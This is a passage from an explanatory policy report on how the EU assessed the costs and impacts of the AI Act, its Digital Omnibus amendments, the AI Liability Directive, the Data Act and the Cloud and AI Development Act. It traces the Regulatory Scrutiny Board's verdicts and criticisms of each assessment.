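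An estimate based on systems that cost €170,000 is of little use for models that cost many millions to train. The nearest thing to a costing came from outside the EU institutions. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the non-profit The Future Society, estimated that Parliament's version would cost developers between 0.07% and 1.34% of what they invest in building a model. The chapter also made the Commission responsible for enforcement, through its AI Office. In 2021 the Commission had expected to need about ten full-time staff at EU level, to support coordination between national authorities.

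Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. The Commission had considered and rejected such a duty. It had expected users' documentation costs to be negligible, so its figures can't be used to estimate what the new duty costs.

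**Further prohibitions.** The final law also bans:

- predicting whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer sensitive traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

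The final Act extends the ban on social scoring to private companies. Legislators also banned some predictive policing, which the Commission had chosen not to ban, without a published comparison of the two approaches.

In 2026 the Commission stated that Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its amendments and that the Council never has. The Commission had an interest in saying so, because criticism of its own shortcuts was growing, but the history of the AI Act supports the claim. Parliament's research service published a review of the Commission's assessment in 2021, yet neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an estimate for the provisions it added. The Council's 2022 text would have left the detailed requirements for general-purpose AI to a later Commission act, which was to follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The final law instead imposed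 obligations directly, without the later act or the assessment.

In 2016, all three institutions agreed that Parliament and the Council would assess their substantial amendments when they considered it "appropriate and necessary". A new chapter for the most prominent AI products on the market seems substantial enough to have warranted an assessment.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the technical standards that firms needed to comply were late. Under the proposal, the obligations would apply once standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

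It also proposed to:

- extend some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones
- replace firms' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training
- drop the registration of systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk category
- give the AI Office more power over systems built on a developer's own general-purpose model.

The Commission treated its simplification packages as urgent and prepared a staff document instead of an impact assessment, so the Board issued no opinion. The Commission estimated that the wider digital package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This figure also includes savings from changes to rules on data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, so it does not measure the savings from the AI amendments alone.

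Administrative savings also do not capture the main effect of a delay. Firms would pay for compliance later, but people would wait longer for protection, by up to 16 months for uses such as recruitment and up to a year for AI in regulated products. An impact assessment would have had to weigh the delayed costs against the delayed protection.

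## How has the Board judged other proposals that touch AI?

The Board later reviewed three more proposals that affect AI and raised some of the same objections it had made to the AI Act. In each case it found some measures too vague to assess and some estimates too weak to rely on. It rejected the Data Act once and the Cloud and AI Development Act twice, and let the AI Liability Directive through with reservations.

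| Proposal | Review | Verdict | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Meeting of 27 October 2021 | Negative | Unclear purpose, scope and measures |
| Data Act | Draft of 13 December 2021 | Positive with reservations | No clear definition of "data" |
| AI Liability Directive | Meeting of 6 April 2022 | Positive with reservations | Incomplete options and poorly supported benefits |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Meeting of 14 January 2026 | Negative | Undefined "sovereign" measures and implausible benefits |
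| Cloud and AI Development Act | Draft of 25 February 2026 | Negative | Missing transition costs and arbitrary assumptions |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Draft of 30 April 2026 | Positive | Migration costs missing from the summary of costs |

The Data Act gives people and firms access to data from the connected products they use and makes it easier to switch cloud providers. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to expand Europe's computing capacity for AI and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies.

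### Data and digital platforms

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Data Act* (2022) found that the first draft of the impact assessment did not make clear which data-sharing problems existing law had left unsolved. The Board also objected that the "fairness" test for contracts merely listed examples of unfairness. It called the choice of public services that could demand data from firms "seemingly arbitrary", because health was included and education was not. The lead department resubmitted the draft less than seven weeks after the meeting. The Board found the analysis of costs and benefits improved, but still wanted a clear definition of "data". It did not question the projected productivity gains of €196.7 billion a year, although the recurring business costs that the department totalled for the whole EU came to only about €235 million.

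The Commission had already proposed two laws on digital platforms in December 2020. The Digital Services Act covers online services, including the algorithms that recommend content, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. So many proposals overlapped that year that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board raised coherence as a main point in 87% of its checklists. The Board's review of the Data Act shows how hard it is to judge coherence while laws are still being negotiated. The Board said the Digital Markets Act already regulated switching between the largest cloud providers, but in October 2021 that act was still a proposal. The Commission had still not designated any cloud provider as a gatekeeper for its cloud services by June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

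### The AI Liability Directive

A person who claims compensation for someone else's fault usually has to prove the damage, the fault and the link between them. This can be very difficult when an AI system is involved. Someone injured by a delivery robot, for example, may be unable to find out why it failed or who was responsible.

The department proposed to make the proof easier. Firms would have to disclose information about their systems that the AI Act required them to record. If a firm had broken the Act's requirements, a court would presume that the breach had caused the damage. Victims would also get help with proving what had happened inside a system. The department compared three options:

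- **Option 1** would ease the burden of proof.
- **Option 2** would add strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm even without being at fault.
- **Option 3** would combine Option 1 with a later review of whether to add strict liability and insurance.

The department preferred Option 3. In *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board objected that Options 1 and 3 contained the same measures, since the Commission could review either law once it had more evidence. The Board said the two options should at least receive equal scores. It also wanted a better explanation of why the department did not prefer Option 2, the only real alternative to Option 1.

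The department's draft also did not discuss an option with political support. In October 2020 the European Parliament had asked for a law on AI liability, and the Board understood its resolution as a call to reverse the burden of proof completely, so that the defendant would have to disprove the claim. The Board accepted that this might not be feasible, but said that in that case the department had to show why.

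The Board also asked how the AI Act would affect the case for the liability law, having asked the reverse in 2020. If the AI Act made systems safer, there would be less harm to compensate, and it was unclear whether the department's studies had taken this into account. The Board asked why the liability law should cover only AI, when national liability rules differed just as much for other products and services.

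### Where the liability figures came from

The department estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, thanks to greater legal certainty and consumer uptake. It took the part of the market that legal uncertainty and fragmentation would affect in 2025 and assumed that the law would increase that part's value by 5%.

The 5% came from an economic study of six uses of AI, including self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and robotic lawnmowers. The study had found gains of 5–7%, but for packages that also included strict liability for some uses, which the department's preferred option left out. The department chose the bottom of the range to be cautious, then applied it to every affected sector. The Board pointed out that the study had not modelled the department's options. It also noted that businesses did not seem to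 expect the benefits to outweigh the costs.

The department expected liability insurance premiums across the EU to rise by €5.35–16.1 million a year, assuming a 15% increase in the share of premiums attributable to AI risks. Comparing this cost directly with the benefit would be misleading, because extra market value is not profit and covers much more than compensation claims.

The department expected victims to save about €2,000 in each case where the new rules applied, mainly on technical experts, while a business defending a claim might have to advance €200–1,600. The law's main purpose was to help more victims get compensation, but the department could not estimate how many more would, because most of the systems in question were not yet on the market.

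### What happened to the directive

The Commission published the proposal in September 2022. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) has an annex explaining how the Commission took Parliament's resolution into account. This is probably a response to the Board's complaint that the draft had ignored the resolution. Another annex covers the proposal's relationship with the AI Act. But the options barely changed. Option 3 was still Option 1 plus a later review, now described as a "staged approach".

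Parliament later ordered its own assessment, by the law professor Philipp Hacker, which appeared in September 2024. Like the Board, Hacker found that the Commission had not explored enough options, and he criticised its thin cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. He recommended extending the law to general-purpose AI and other software, and making it a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country.

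In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. Negotiators had not settled how far the EU should go beyond national liability law, one of the questions the Board had raised in 2022.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day, did become law in 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI systems, without requiring victims to prove fault. The Commission had prepared separate impact assessments for the two reforms because they covered different routes to compensation. Without the AI Liability Directive, people whose claims fall outside product liability still depend on national rules, such as those on fault.

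### Two rejections for the cloud proposal

European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies control more than 70% of the market. The Commission worries that foreign governments could demand access to European data, or that a provider could cut off its services. Part of its answer was to steer public bodies towards "sovereign" cloud services, which would be better protected against both risks.

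In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found that the first draft did not define "sovereign" clearly. It asked for the criteria, the level of independence the EU wanted, and the technical conditions for reaching it. Without these, nobody could work out which companies would qualify or how many public bodies would have to change provider. The Board also asked why European firms had lost market share, since a law that favoured them might not fix problems with their price or quality.

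The Board was unusually blunt about the benefits, calling the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible". The department had assumed, for example, that smaller European providers would run much more energy-efficient data centres, and that EU-funded research would achieve better results than the world's largest cloud companies. The Board asked how this would happen, and told the department to put a value only on benefits that clearly followed from the law and were supported by evidence.

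The department submitted a second draft on 25 February, six weeks after the January meeting. The Board acknowledged some improvements but found the key measures still not specific enough. The department had admitted that some of its assumptions were arbitrary, including those on European firms' future market share and the extra price of sovereign services. The Board observed that these assumptions appeared to drive the results.

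The second draft also left out much of the transition cost. A public body that changes cloud provider may have to move its data, adapt its software and retest everything. European providers might need time and money to develop services they did not yet offer, and could pass those costs on to customers. The Board concluded that the report "does not adequately inform the decision-making".

### How the proposal got a third review

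A second rejection is final "as a rule", but the Board noted that the department could seek political guidance on whether to proceed. Commissioner Dombrovskis presumably made that decision. In the memorandum that accompanies the proposal, the Commission does not say who allowed the third submission or mention either rejection. It says only that it submitted the "final version" on 30 April and received a positive opinion on 8 May. An annex to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) does cover the earlier opinions, with the department's response to each objection.

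The department was under pressure by then. The proposal had been due earlier in the year, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in April that the Commission had postponed it to 27 May. *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported the same month that some of the lobbying came from within the Commission. The third draft reached the Board less than four weeks before the planned publication date. The Board approved it in eight days, compared with an average of almost three weeks to review a resubmitted draft in 2020. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June.

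### What changed

The biggest change was to the definition of sovereignty. The department replaced the second draft's single standard, which had exemptions, with four levels. According to the European Commission, providers would assess themselves for Level 1, while outside auditors would check their services for Levels 2 to 4. Foreign providers could reach Level 2, but only European providers could reach Levels 3 and 4.

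Governments would assess which level each public service needed, and could spread the changes over their normal investment cycles. This made the law more proportionate, because a public body handling harmless data would not need the same protection as one handling state secrets. It also made the cost less predictable, because it would depend on what each government decided.

The department also assessed who could supply these services. It counted 226 European providers that could reach Level 3 if they chose to, but few that could currently reach Level 4. It then compared three European providers with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and found that the European firms offered broadly equivalent versions of the most widely used services. This is useful evidence that alternatives exist, but not that those firms could take on a large share of the public sector's work.

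The published assessment now includes the cost of moving software between providers. The Commission's central estimate is €86.3 billion if about 6,400 public bodies moved every application that needed Level 2 or above, which is about 30% of the applications already in the cloud. It regards this as a maximum. It considers it more plausible that public bodies would move about 6% of applications over three years: all of those that need Level 4 and about half of those that need Level 3.

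At the same time, the Commission stopped quantifying some of the benefits, including the effect of a larger market share for European firms, and now describes them only in words. This is better than giving a precise number based on arbitrary assumptions, but readers can no longer compare the cost of the transition with an estimate of the wider economic gains. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reported that the Commission still wants European providers to reach a 30% market share by 2035.

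### Changes after the last review

In its third opinion, the Board asked the department to explain proposed criteria for public contracts, which were meant to reduce reliance on countries that supplied too much of the market. The Board wanted to know why the department had set the threshold at 50%. The department instead rewrote the criteria to reward value added in the EU. The Board apparently never assessed the new version, since a positive opinion requires no further review.

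The Commission also describes these criteria as voluntary for public buyers in the impact assessment but as mandatory in the memorandum. The impact assessment describes sovereignty Level 3 as reserved for European firms, but the proposal would let foreign providers qualify if the Commission recognises their countries.

The Board paid little attention to the parts of the proposal that deal most directly with AI. The proposal would let the Commission designate "frontier AI priority projects" and support their access to computing power, but the Board did not discuss this in any of its three opinions.

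### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is now before Parliament and the Council. Parliament presented a report on it in November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). European Parliament Research's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. Several European organisations support the proposal. Critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and fear losing access to the market.

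Others think it is too weak. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, conclude that the sovereignty rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. They argue that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers mainly as an information security problem. If they are right, the transition may cost much less than €86.3 billion, but only because few public bodies would change provider.
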